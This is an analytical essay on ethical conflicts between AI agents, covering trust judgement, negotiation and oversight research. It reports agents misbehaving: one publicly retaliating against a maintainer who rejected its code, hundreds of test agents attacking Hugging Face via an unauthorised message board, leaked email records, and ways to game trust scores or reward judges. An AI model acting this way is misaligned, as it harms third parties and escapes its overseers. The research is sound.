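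HackerNoon reports that the agent argued, "Judge the code, not the coder". It complained that Shambaugh had accepted his own 25% improvement in speed but rejected its 36% improvement. If those figures are comparable, users had some claim to the faster code. But the project's rule protects volunteers' time and newcomers' chance to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that volunteers can review 30 submissions a week and receive 20 from people and 100 from agents. If they pick at random, they will review only about five of the 20 from people. Even if every submission were good, the reviewers would have more than they could handle, as the remote assistants did in the robotaxi stoppage.

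Shambaugh had a claim not to be publicly attacked for applying the project's rule, whether or not the code was good. He could reject the submission but had no authority over what the agent published elsewhere. Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, suggests that if agents wrote its articles or sat the profession's exams, volunteers would probably identify and discipline the people who had created them. That is easier in a profession whose members are known than in a software project that accepts contributions from strangers.

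### Participation and dissent in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so this was not a conflict between different owners' agents. But Hugging Face and its users had not delegated anything to them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack.

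At least one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's behaviour to be malicious, but this does not mean that the other 500 or so agents objected. Some may never have read the relevant messages, or may have had other work to do. Refusing also does little for the people under attack if hundreds of other agents continue and no one warns anybody who could stop them.

### How well the six features fit

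ETHICAA derived its six features from cases that all contained a conflict. The Wikipedia redirects add a case without a conflict. In the table, "human loss" means a likely loss of autonomy, privacy or dignity, which covers both versions of that feature. Common welfare counts as present if the decision affects people other than the agent's owner and the person making the request.

| Case | Human loss | No central control | Responsibility at stake | Common welfare at stake | Exceeds the agent's model | Normally forbidden acts |
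|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: redirects | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Wikipedia: deleted references | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Ash: secret password | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Ash: 124 email records | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Ash and Flux: nine-day exchange | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
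| Ash: complaint about a post | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Ash: false accusation | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Matplotlib | Present | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present |
| Hugging Face | Unknown | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present |

All of these cases lack central control, so that feature cannot distinguish them. The number of features is not a reliable guide either. The case of the deleted references has five of the six, but the harm was slight and easy to repair. Human loss is a more useful test because it is absent from the three cases with the least at stake, but the earlier case of the dog on the road showed that it is not sufficient.

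Several of these ratings are debatable. The cases involving Ash arguably had central control, like ETHICAA's aircraft case, because Ash's owner could overrule it. The agent's model is rated "unknown" for matplotlib because an outsider cannot tell whether the agent failed to understand the purpose of the project's rule or understood it and attacked Shambaugh anyway. In the Hugging Face attack, at least one agent recognised malicious behaviour, but that does not show what the others understood.

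### What incident reports cannot show

Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits and requires bots to have separate accounts, so researchers can count harmless encounters as well as conflicts. Geiger and Halfaker found that between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles reverted other bots. If at most 4% of those reverts were conflicts, then conflicts made up no more than about four in every 10,000 bot edits to articles. This figure leaves out disputes that did not lead to reverts. Wikipedia also checks bots before admitting them, so the figure may not apply to systems without such checks.

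The other cases provide no comparable rate. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, which a single example can prove, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also did not record every unsuccessful attack, so readers cannot estimate the risk in ordinary use from the proportion of their case reports that describe a failure.

Published incidents could make agents seem either more dangerous or safer than they are. The matplotlib dispute doesn't show how often agents retaliate when their code is rejected, because it would have attracted the same attention whether one in ten does or one in a million. A volunteer who rejects an agent's code and hears nothing more has little reason to write about it. Some harmful encounters also go unreported, for example when an agent sends private emails to a stranger and its owner never finds out.

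To estimate how often rejected agents retaliate, researchers would need to count all agent submissions, including those that end without retaliation. That is difficult when accounts are not labelled as run by a person or a program. In the matplotlib case, one of Willison's clues that a program ran the account was a row of crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on its profile.

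## Can one agent judge the ethics of another?

The matplotlib volunteers had to decide how to treat an agent whose owner and rules they did not know. Agents in an open system face the same decision whenever they delegate a task, share data or accept an offer. A 2018 report by Boissier and colleagues gives the example of a trading agent that follows the principles of responsible investment but cannot tell whether other agents do. A hospital might similarly want its agent to release patients' records only to agents that comply with a medical code.

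To choose partners well, an agent needs a standard for judging other agents' behaviour, as well as the ability to observe it. The rule-following agents in Tennant and colleagues' simulations saw every potential partner's last move and still chose partners that exploited them.

### Four steps from a situation to a verdict

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) proposed a four-step "ethical judgement process" that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. ETHICAA funded its development.

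| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The state of the world | The agent's beliefs and desires |
| Evaluation | Beliefs, desires, and the conditions and consequences of each action | Possible actions and desirable actions |
| Goodness | Beliefs, desires, actions, moral values and moral rules | Moral actions |
| Rightness | Possible, desirable and moral actions, with ethical principles in order of preference | Rightful actions |

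In the goodness step, the agent first links actions to values. For example, giving to a poor agent supports generosity. The agent then uses its moral rules to rate the action or the value in that situation. An action can be moral even if the agent cannot perform it or does not want to, so the sets of possible, desirable and moral actions may overlap only partly. In the last step, the agent uses these three sets to approve or reject every action under each ethical principle. If the principles disagree, it follows the order of preference among them.

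Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last step with a case based on Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B unless B cooperates. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with C. It can tell C the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

Suppose B considers telling the truth. One of B's principles allows any possible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports, so B may tell the truth because doing so is honest and avoids trouble. A second principle rules out any action that at least one moral rule forbids, including telling the truth here, because it would help C commit a murder. B's third principle, the doctrine of double effect, permits an action with a bad effect only if the action is not wrong in itself, the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the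 good one, and there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

| Action | At least one reason for it | No moral rule against it | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Approved | Rejected | Approved |
| Lie | Approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| Refuse to answer | Approved | Approved | Approved |

B ranks double effect first, then the second principle, then the first. Double effect rules out lying, and the second principle then favours refusing over telling the truth. Without the second principle to break the tie, B would face a dilemma between two equally rightful actions.

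The entries in this table are open to dispute. Many people would deny that double effect lets B reveal A's hiding place to a killer. Refusing to answer passes every test even though C may kill B for it, because B has no moral rule about its own life. The procedure usefully exposes such assumptions but cannot correct them. Cointe and colleagues accept that their ethical principles need more precise definitions.

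### Robin Hood judges Little John

An agent judges another by running the same four steps and checking whether the other agent's action is among the rightful ones. The judge can use its own beliefs, rules and principles, or replace some with those of the agent it is judging.

Cointe and colleagues demonstrated this with a small logic program. Its main agent, Robin Hood, believes that Paul is the only poor agent and that generosity to the poor is moral. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. His favourite principle requires an action to be possible, desirable and moral, and none of his 11 options meets all three conditions. His next principle allows a moral action as long as he has no desire to avoid it, so the rightful action is to give money to Paul.

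Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich. Judging blindly, with only his own knowledge, Robin finds this unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor, and when Robin judges the gift using Little John's beliefs instead of his own, he finds it ethical. The conflict looked moral, but it came from their different beliefs about who needed the money, since they agreed about generosity.

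Robin could also have borrowed other parts of Little John's reasoning. Each substitution answers a different question.

| What the judge borrows | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Would the judge have done this? |
| Beliefs and desires | Would the judge have done this in the other agent's situation? |
| Moral values and rules | Does the action fit the other agent's duties, such as a physician's? |
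| Ethical principles and their order | Does the other agent balance morals and desires as the judge would? |
| Everything | Did the other agent follow its own ethics? |

More information about an agent does not always make a judge's verdict more accurate. A judge that relies entirely on the agent's own beliefs and values tests only whether the agent acts consistently with them. The malicious agents in Tennant and colleagues' simulations would pass that test whenever they betrayed a cooperator. Using only the agent's beliefs is safer, because it excuses honest mistakes without excusing bad aims, but the judge still has to decide whether a mistake was reasonable.

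The procedure is also harsh because it treats every action except the best available one as unethical. As long as Robin can give to Paul, he would judge both an agent that courts Marian and one that steals from her to be unethical. A judge with a middle category for acceptable but suboptimal actions would be more useful for choosing partners.

### From single verdicts to trust

One verdict is a poor basis for trust, so Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, extended the procedure to repeated observations. The 2018 report contains the details. A judge first decides whether each action it observes conforms to its own ethics. It then calculates an "image" of the other agent:

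image = total weight of conforming actions ÷ total weight of all observed actions

The image ranges from 0 to 1. In the demonstration, an image below 0.4 was "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 was "neutral", and anything higher was "congruent". The judge trusts an agent once its image reaches a chosen level.

The weights can represent forgiveness by counting recent behaviour more than older behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks the judge's rules in its first two trades and keeps them in the next three. With equal weights, its image is 3/5, or 0.6. If the weights rise from 1 for the oldest trade to 5 for the newest, its image is 12/15, or 0.8. An agent that keeps the rules three times and then breaks them twice also gets 0.6 with equal weights, but only 0.4 with rising ones. Rising weights therefore distinguish an agent that is improving from one that is getting worse. The model can also represent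 tolerance, by setting a low moral standard until the judge has observed enough of the agent's behaviour.

A judge has one ethical image of each agent but can have several moral images, each based on a different set of rules, so it might trust an agent's honesty but distrust its environmental record. The judge's own moral rules can also take trust into account, for example by treating it as irresponsible to delegate a task to an agent known for unethical conduct. Judging is also an action, so an agent can have a rule against forming an opinion on too little evidence.

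Boissier and colleagues tested the model in a simulated asset market. Some agents placed random orders to create activity. Others speculated on price trends but also had moral rules about the companies, such as rules on nuclear power or environmental labels. These ethical agents were split into three groups with different moral views. The images of agents that shared the judge's ethics stayed similar, while those of most other agents slowly moved towards a value that reflected their behaviour.

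Some random traders' images stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because their assigned assets gave them no chance to do anything the judge considered moral, or anything it considered wrong. A program without any ethics could therefore earn a perfect image, which would not predict its behaviour if its owner assigned it a different asset. The model ignores intentions and cannot distinguish whether an agent's conduct fails to conform because of its rules, its principles or its view of the situation. A judge could therefore repeat Robin Hood's mistake about Little John in every trade and come to distrust the other agent.

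### Judges that train other agents

Judging agents can also shape conduct directly, by supplying the rewards from which other agents learn. Chaput, Duval and colleagues tried this in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021), using a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network whose members both produce and consume energy. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the set-up, in which each learning agent manages a household, an office or a school. At every step the agent chooses six amounts, including how much energy to take from the local grid, which also has a hydropower plant, and how much to buy from the national grid, which uses more polluting sources.

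The doctoral thesis *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022) lists four values for the grid: comfort, affordability, equal access and environmental sustainability. Each judge represents one value. In the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the judges use only the goodness step of the earlier procedure, since the action has already happened. A judge rates each of the six amounts as moral, immoral or neutral. Its score is the number of moral ratings divided by the total number of moral and immoral ratings, or 0.5 if all are neutral. The learning agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores.

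The chapter gives an example with two judges and three amounts. The first judge gives one moral and two neutral ratings, so its score is 1. The second gives one moral and two immoral ratings, so its score is 1/3. The reward is 2/3.

The learning agents adapted their behaviour to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed during the experiment. But in the thesis's final chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput concedes that the results could have been better and that the rules were "perhaps too naive". One rule in the appendix *Logic-based rules* shows a likely reason. Under this rule, any purchase of more than 100 units of energy counts equally against the grid's autonomy. A household that cut its purchases from 2,000 units to 200 would get the same rating and no sign that it was improving.

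A second version replaced the rules with arguments for and against an action. Separate arguments can apply if an agent consumes 10%, 20% or 30% more than average, so the reward can change gradually. Arguments can also defeat one another. If an agent learns to hoard energy so that it can earn rewards by giving it away later, the designers can add an argument about hoarding that defeats the one about generosity. This makes a known exploit easier to fix, although it does not prevent every exploit.

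Averaging the scores could also teach an agent to sacrifice one value entirely, because an action that fully satisfies three judges and completely fails the fourth earns 0.75, more than an action that scores 2/3 with all four. Chaput's third set of experiments kept the scores separate. If no available action met the user's minimum for every value, the agent treated the situation as a dilemma and asked the user to choose. It then repeated that choice in situations the user had defined as similar.

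Later work has kept the judge but changed the feedback it gives. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a judge, who may be human, intervenes only when the agent violates an obligation. The judge names the obligation and the fact that gave rise to it, and the agent follows the correction whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. A reason identifies what was wrong, which a reward of 2/3 does not. However, if the list of relevant facts omits something important, the agent will also apply the correction where it should not. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) builds on the argument-based version and again has one judge for each value during training.

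All this work assumes that somebody can impose judges on the agents. Chaput's learning agents could not see one another's data, but a central component needed some of it to calculate their rewards. Judges in an open system cannot set rewards for an agent that another company has already trained. They can only observe it and decide whether to interact with it. The experiments also took place in a simulator, with values and rules that the designers had chosen.

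### Hidden and false ethics

A fully informed judgement requires access to the other agent's beliefs, rules and principles, but an agent in an open system may keep these private or publish false ones. Boissier and colleagues therefore want agents to rely mainly on observed behaviour, although behaviour is often compatible with several sets of rules. In their example, Little John thinks stealing from the poor is immoral, while Friar Tuck thinks all stealing is immoral. An observer who has seen them only with poor travellers cannot tell their rules apart, even though the rules differ on whether it is immoral to steal from a rich one.

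A dishonest agent can exploit this by behaving well when little is at stake. Suppose it honours 99 trades worth €10 each and then cheats in one worth €10,000. With all trades weighted equally, its image is still 0.99. If the judge weights each trade by its value, the image falls to about 0.09, but only after the loss. An agent that knew the thresholds in the market demonstration could also break the judge's rules in four of every ten trades and still count as congruent.

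An agent that has seen little of another's behaviour can ask other agents what they have observed, and so judge it by reputation. This spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. When an outside agent wrongly listed Ash as a password thief, any agent that relied on the list would have accepted the error without having seen anything itself. If a report included the evidence behind its verdict, other agents could at least check it.

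### Agents without readable rules

The procedure was designed for agents whose beliefs and rules are explicit. Cointe and colleagues criticised systems that learn ethics from examples because the knowledge in those systems is not explicit, which makes it hard for agents with different principles to cooperate. Language models pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. A judge cannot borrow a list of moral rules from a language model, so it can either judge the model blindly or try to reconstruct what the model believed from the messages the model received.

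An agent could ask another for its principles, but the answers would be weak evidence because some agents lie and because, as Erisken and colleagues found, models' moral ratings can change with the wording of a question. The image a judge forms from an agent's conduct avoids this problem, but if an owner replaces the model behind an account, the image still describes the old model. Judges should therefore reset or discount an image when they learn of such a change, which owners would have to announce.

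A language model could also serve as the judge. It can read a description of an incident without anybody translating the facts into logic, so it could judge far more situations. But if its verdict depends on the wording, an agent could improve its image by describing its actions more favourably. Explicit rules are cruder, but anyone can inspect them and apply them consistently.

### The cost of judging

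Judging a single action by simple rules takes little computation. In the argument-based smart grid, the time to find the acceptable arguments grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks between them. With 50 buildings, four judges would deliver 200 verdicts at each step, which is easy for a computer.

The work grows quickly when every agent judges every other one. A hundred agents would keep 9,900 images, and 10,000 would keep almost 100 million. A judge that borrows beliefs must also maintain a separate model of each agent it judges. Agents can limit the work by judging only those they might deal with, although they will then know least about newcomers.

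Long-term consequences are even harder to judge, and over an unlimited future they are impossible to compute. Cointe and colleagues consider only short-term actions. Chaput's judges assess the current step and leave the learning agent to discover its later consequences, which works in a simulator because the agent can make thousands of mistakes there without causing harm.

### Excluding agents that merely differ

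Past conduct is of little use for judging an agent in an unfamiliar situation. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) therefore bases trust on values, on the premise that agents should trust each other more if they share more values. This is sensible when a shared value bears on the task, but as a general rule it would lead agents to avoid honest, competent partners with different priorities.

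A blind judgement has the same effect. If the two cities' dispatch policies led their ambulance programs to make different choices in half of all calls, each program's image of the other would be 0.5. A program that required a congruent image would refuse to cooperate, even though the other had followed its own city's policy. Judging each program by its own ethics would avoid this problem, but it would also approve a program whose policy was to exploit its partners.

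Membership of a group can make exclusion worse. In another of Boissier and colleagues' examples, the Sheriff of Nottingham learns that Friar Tuck has joined Robin Hood's band and may change his opinion of him without having seen him do anything new. Joining a band of thieves is some evidence about a person, but it is weak evidence about Friar Tuck, who thinks stealing is immoral and may have joined to give money to the poor.

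Separate moral images offer a better basis for cooperation than one overall verdict. The two ambulance programs could judge each other only on whether they report available ambulances truthfully and lend them when they have promised to. Someone still has to choose which rules count, and if a city included its own dispatch policy, its program would again judge the other by that policy.

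## Can agents negotiate or agree on a settlement?

Two agents that trust each other can still need the same lift at the same moment. Suppose two airport robots are each pushing a passenger's wheelchair, and the lift has room for only one. One robot has to go first, but they may not need to settle which passenger has the better claim.

### Detecting, handling and resolving a conflict

An agent detects a conflict when it recognises that no available action meets every requirement. It handles the conflict by limiting the harm while the disagreement remains, for example by waiting, following a default rule or passing control to a person. The parties resolve the conflict when they accept an outcome, or when circumstances change and their requirements no longer clash, for example because a second lift arrives.

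Rakow and colleagues propose a design in which a driverless car detects conflicts, resolves those within its authority and delegates the rest. They distinguish delegating a conflict, which makes somebody else responsible for resolving it, from transferring control of the car. A driver who is suddenly given control can steer, but she cannot resolve a conflict that nobody has explained to her, so the car should explain it during the handover.

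It can be reasonable to handle a conflict without resolving it. If the robots at the lift follow a first-come, first-served rule, one passenger waits a minute or two. To resolve the conflict, somebody would have to compare a leg injury with the risk of missing a flight, and both passengers would have to reveal private facts. Agents may also lack the authority to settle a dispute. The two cities' ambulance programs can follow a rule for calls at the boundary, but only the cities can change their policies on fairness.

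A default rule still favours some people over others. First come, first served favours people who move quickly, so the same slow passengers may lose out at every lift. Handling a conflict without resolving it is therefore suitable when the losses are small, reversible and spread across different people.

### How RobEthiChor's robots negotiate

In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) present software that lets two robots negotiate over the use of a lift or a narrow corridor on their users' behalf. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics", the rules set by an authority, and "soft ethics", individuals' own ethical preferences. The robots always follow the rules and negotiate only about the preferences.

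Each user creates an ethical profile in an app. The profile lists "dispositions", such as giving precedence to injured people, and the user grades each one for a particular setting. The paper gives these grades for a user called Alice.

| Give precedence to | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | – |
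| People with serious medical conditions | – | 3 |

Users also tell their robots which conditions currently apply to them. When both robots need the same resource, one makes an offer, which names the task it wants to perform and one of its user's conditions. The other robot evaluates the offer with its own user's grades:

value of offer = grades for the sender's disclosed conditions − grades for all the receiver's own conditions

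The receiver accepts if the value is above zero. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, and the robots keep taking turns. Each new offer reveals one more condition, starting with those the sender's user grades highest. The robots never exchange profiles, so each learns some of the other user's conditions but none of the grades.

In the paper's example, Alice has a leg injury, and Bob is elderly and about to miss his flight. Bob's robot first discloses his age. By Alice's airport grades, this offer is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so her robot rejects it and discloses her injury. Bob's robot rejects that offer and adds his emergency. The new offer is worth 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 to Alice, so her robot accepts and Bob takes the lift. (The paper's own sum for the first offer uses 4 for Alice's injury, which is her hospital grade, but the outcome is the same.)

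A robot that has no more conditions to disclose sends empty offers while it receives the other robot's. If both run out of conditions, the negotiation ends without agreement and a built-in rule applies, such as first come, first served. The robot that has to give way can wait, find another lift or plan a different route. Emergencies and the organisation's priorities can override the negotiation at any stage.

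### What the trials measured

Memon and colleagues installed the software on two small wheeled robots and invented ten users, with 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions between them. The robots negotiated for each of the 45 pairs of users, four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. One researcher had worked out the expected results by hand, and a second had checked them independently.

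| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 180 | 180 |
| Reached agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| No agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |
| Finished in under 0.8 seconds | 83.9% | 91.1% |

Every outcome matched the expected one, so the software applied its rule correctly each time. The agreement rates mainly reflect how willing the researchers made their invented users to give way. Since each pair got the same result in all four runs, the rates represent 35 and 33 pairs out of 45. The setting also mattered, since 16 pairs had different outcomes in the airport and the hospital. For instance, with the fuller profiles used in the trials, Alice and Bob reached no agreement at the airport, but Alice went first in the hospital.

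Negotiations took 0.672 seconds on average and never more than 1.069 seconds. In a stress test with 100 dispositions and 100 active conditions per user, the average rose to 11.5 seconds on the robots and 6.25 seconds on an external computer. The time depends mostly on the number of rounds, and so on how many conditions a user has. No real passenger has 100 conditions, so the software is fast enough for a lift. It may be too slow for an emergency on a road, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 19 metres in 0.672 seconds.

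The trials did not test whether passengers would accept the results. Memon and colleagues had no profiles from real users and plan to study acceptance separately.

### One robot with two users

A single robot can face the same kind of choice if someone interrupts it while it is helping another person. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure to this case. The robot holds both users' profiles and alternates between them, making an offer based on one user's conditions and evaluating it with the other's grades.

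In their example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when an elderly man, Bob, asks the way to a pharmacy. The grades are new for this scenario. Bob's offer comes first because he interrupted. Alice grades elderly people 2, people with a small child 4 and people in urgency 3, so the offer is worth 2 − (4 + 3) = −5 to her. The robot rejects it on her behalf and tells Bob's side that she has a small child. Bob grades people with a small child 5 and elderly people 4, so the counter-offer is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to him, and the robot continues to help Alice.

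Reichert and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with ten fictional users. Each pair negotiated twice, with roles swapped the second time, and all 90 outcomes matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. Apart from a few outliers, decisions in a separate speed test took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly a second to load the interrupting user's data. Using one robot protects privacy better than using two, because neither user's conditions leave the machine and the robot deletes a user's data once it stops serving them.

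It is closer to arbitration than to negotiation, though, because one program holds all the information and applies the rule for both sides. The paper's abstract says the framework supports negotiation among several users, but it was tested only with pairs. The paper suggests running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, and acknowledges that combining them needs its own policy.

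A simple example shows why. Suppose three people, A, B and C, each have one condition and grade the conditions as follows.

| Grades given by | A's condition | B's condition | C's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A gives way to B, B gives way to C, and C gives way to A. Every pair reaches an agreement, but the three agreements together do not determine whom the robot should help first.

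### Does bargaining power decide the result?

Users at the lift can't offer money or make threats, but some still have more power than others. If Alice grades injuries 5 and everything else 0, her robot will never give way to an uninjured passenger. It will also win against anyone who grades injuries above his own conditions. Generous users therefore lose to stubborn ones, much as unconditional cooperators lost to selfish agents in Tennant and colleagues' work.

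Reichert and colleagues argue that the procedure does not privilege the user, because a grade for emergencies applies to everyone's emergencies. A profile therefore cannot put Alice first by name, but she can still give the highest grade to whatever condition she has.

The default rule, which applies when negotiation fails, also affects bargaining power. If the rule is first come, first served and Alice reached the lift first, she gets it even without an agreement, so only Bob needs one. Drawing lots instead would remove the advantage of arriving first, although a stubborn user would still win against a generous one.

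Users who value their privacy are at a disadvantage too. Both systems let people withhold a condition, but a passenger who does not want to reveal her pregnancy gives the other side less reason to let her go first. Someone who invented a condition would gain an advantage. Reichert and colleagues leave systematic deception to future work, though their robot can check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that a flight is about to leave.

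Adding up grades also favours people with many conditions. Alice's airport grades give an elderly, injured traveller with a pet 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points, but an emergency only 5. If Alice's only condition were an emergency, her robot would give up the lift to this traveller, even though she considers emergencies the most important condition.

When both users are very generous, the order of the offers can decide the result. Suppose Alice grades elderly people 5 and injured people 1, while Bob does the reverse. Whichever robot makes the first offer gets the lift, because the other accepts at once. The order never mattered in the trials, so presumably no two of the invented users were like this.

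### Three alternatives to negotiating each case

Alice can tailor her grades because she knows which conditions she has. People who choose a rule before they know who will be injured or late have less reason to favour themselves. Memon and colleagues cite Nallur and Collier (2019) to support the idea that autonomous systems may need to reach agreements that fit their users' moral beliefs. Such agreements could cover general rules as well as single cases. For example, an airport and the robots' owners might agree that passengers whose gate closes within 15 minutes go first and everyone else goes in order of arrival.

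Under this rule, the robots need no profiles and nobody gains by changing a grade. But an injured passenger in severe pain has to wait for someone who is merely late. In an open system, a company that brings in robots later won't have taken part in the agreement, so the airport would have to require it to accept the rule before its robots can enter, much as Wikipedia approves bots before they edit.

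*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents an approach to reaching moral agreement among stakeholders through norms and argumentation. Memon and colleagues describe the approach as an artificial agent that uses rules to combine stakeholders' moral values into a single ethical theory. The lift example suggests how arguments could supplement grades. If Bob argues that he will miss his flight, his airline might reply that it has a seat for him on another flight 20 minutes later. That reply would defeat Bob's argument however highly Alice grades emergencies, and it would come from a stakeholder that has no robot at the lift.

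Arguments do not always produce a single answer. The argument-based model of ETHICAA's monitoring program sometimes ended with three acceptable sets, and somebody then had to choose between them. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adds that approaches like Jiminy use combining rules that designers fix in advance, whereas the values at stake may change.

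Rakow and colleagues propose a third method, the value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain specifies the conditions in which a vehicle can operate safely, such as on motorways in daylight. The value-aligned version also ranks goals, specifies which of them the vehicle may sacrifice by itself, and sets conditions for entering and leaving the domain. Designers derive the ranking from the values of the people affected.

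In the paper's example, a car on a motorway may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic, which rank equally. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. Control can pass to a driver, a remote operator or an oversight system, or the car can switch to another domain with a different ranking.

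The car also estimates the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. This matters because many cars may ask for help at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout. Rakow and colleagues present the method as a design and report no trials. The method determines which of its own goals a car may give up, but two cars that rank their goals differently can still aim for the same gap in the traffic. They would then need a shared rule or a negotiation.

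| Method | What agents exchange during the conflict | What happens if the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation in RobEthiChor | Users' conditions | A default rule applies |
| Rule agreed in advance | Nothing, if each can observe the relevant facts | Agents follow a rule that suits the case badly |
| Argumentation | Reasons and supporting facts | Someone chooses among the remaining options |
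| Value-aligned domain | An explanation for whoever takes over | The car performs its fallback manoeuvre |

### Is it enough to check each agent separately?

A designer might hope to avoid most conflicts by giving every agent a filter that blocks unacceptable actions. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, compared such filters in a simulation. Four agents crossed a square workspace, each heading straight for a randomly chosen goal. A filter could adjust each intended movement by choosing the action that minimised this quantity:

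(change from the intended action)² + *η* × (total violation of the norms)

The constant *η* sets how strongly the filter enforces the norms. The individual filter applied only norms about each agent's own behaviour. The pairwise version added a minimum distance between any two agents, and the full version also added a collective norm against deadlock, in which agents block one another. The near-collision rate is the percentage of time steps in which agents came too close, not a count of crashes. The results are averages over 200 runs.

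| Filter | Near-collision rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Individual | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Individual and pairwise | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Individual, pairwise and collective | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Individual checks made almost no difference, while pairwise checks cut near-collisions to about a sixth but lowered the task completion rate by four percentage points. The benefit of the collective check is doubtful. It changed both figures by only 0.7 points, which may be chance, since the standard errors are reported only as below 1%. It also did not raise the completion rate, as a norm against deadlock might have done.

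Individual filters did poorly partly because the researchers defined them without a norm about distance, and a filter without one cannot keep agents apart. A robot that sensed its neighbours and kept its own distance would be running a pairwise check by itself. The experiment therefore shows that checks must cover the relations between agents, but not that a central controller has to run them.

In a decentralised system, agents would still have to divide the work of correcting course. Two approaching robots will come too close if each leaves the correction to the other, and they may swerve to the same side if both correct. Batzorig and colleagues leave open how agents should share this responsibility. The number of pairs also grows quickly, as it does when agents judge one another, although a robot could ignore others that are far away. The researchers call their evaluation illustrative and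 did not compare the filters with other safety methods. They intend the same mathematics to cover norms such as fairness and privacy, but fairness is much harder to measure than distance.

### Values that change while the system runs

RobEthiChor takes users' profiles as given, but Autili and colleagues argue that designers cannot settle ethical preferences once and for all. They give the example of an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance accurate data, battery charge, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, and how much filming is acceptable may depend on whether the drone is over a nature reserve or a housing estate.

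Asking people for more precise preferences does not always remove the uncertainty, because people can reasonably interpret the same requirement differently. Two residents might both ask the drone to respect their privacy but disagree about whether a blurred picture of a garden violates it. Autili and colleagues therefore want designers to specify how a system will collect and revise preferences, detect conflicts and stay within legal limits, instead of specifying every ethical choice in advance.

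The drone's values also have no common scale, the problem that Ghasemi and Crowley raised about rewards. More frequent flights, for example, improve the data but disturb more animals. Autili and colleagues want negotiation to keep such values separate. But their paper is a research agenda, and they leave open how such a negotiation would reach a decision in time.

Revising preferences during operation also allows manipulation, which Autili and colleagues list as an open problem. If the drone changed its route in response to complaints, a few persistent residents could divert it over a quieter street. Autili and colleagues want systems to record the preferences and constraints behind each change, which would help the other residents notice and object.

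### Who is missing from the negotiation?

The drone's operator can take part in a negotiation, but many residents may not know that one is happening, and the animals cannot take part. Autili and colleagues point out that who takes part affects whether an outcome is legitimate. Memon and colleagues exclude third parties from their system, and Reichert and colleagues' robot serves only registered customers. Alice's and Bob's robots could agree to use the lift one after the other while Carol, who has no robot and may need the lift more than either, waits for both.

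A program could represent people like Carol. Rakow and colleagues' imaginary agent E similarly represents an agent's moral and social obligations, but the car can always ignore it. A representative that could refuse an offer would protect absent people better. Somebody would still have to choose its grades, which might differ from the ones Carol would give.

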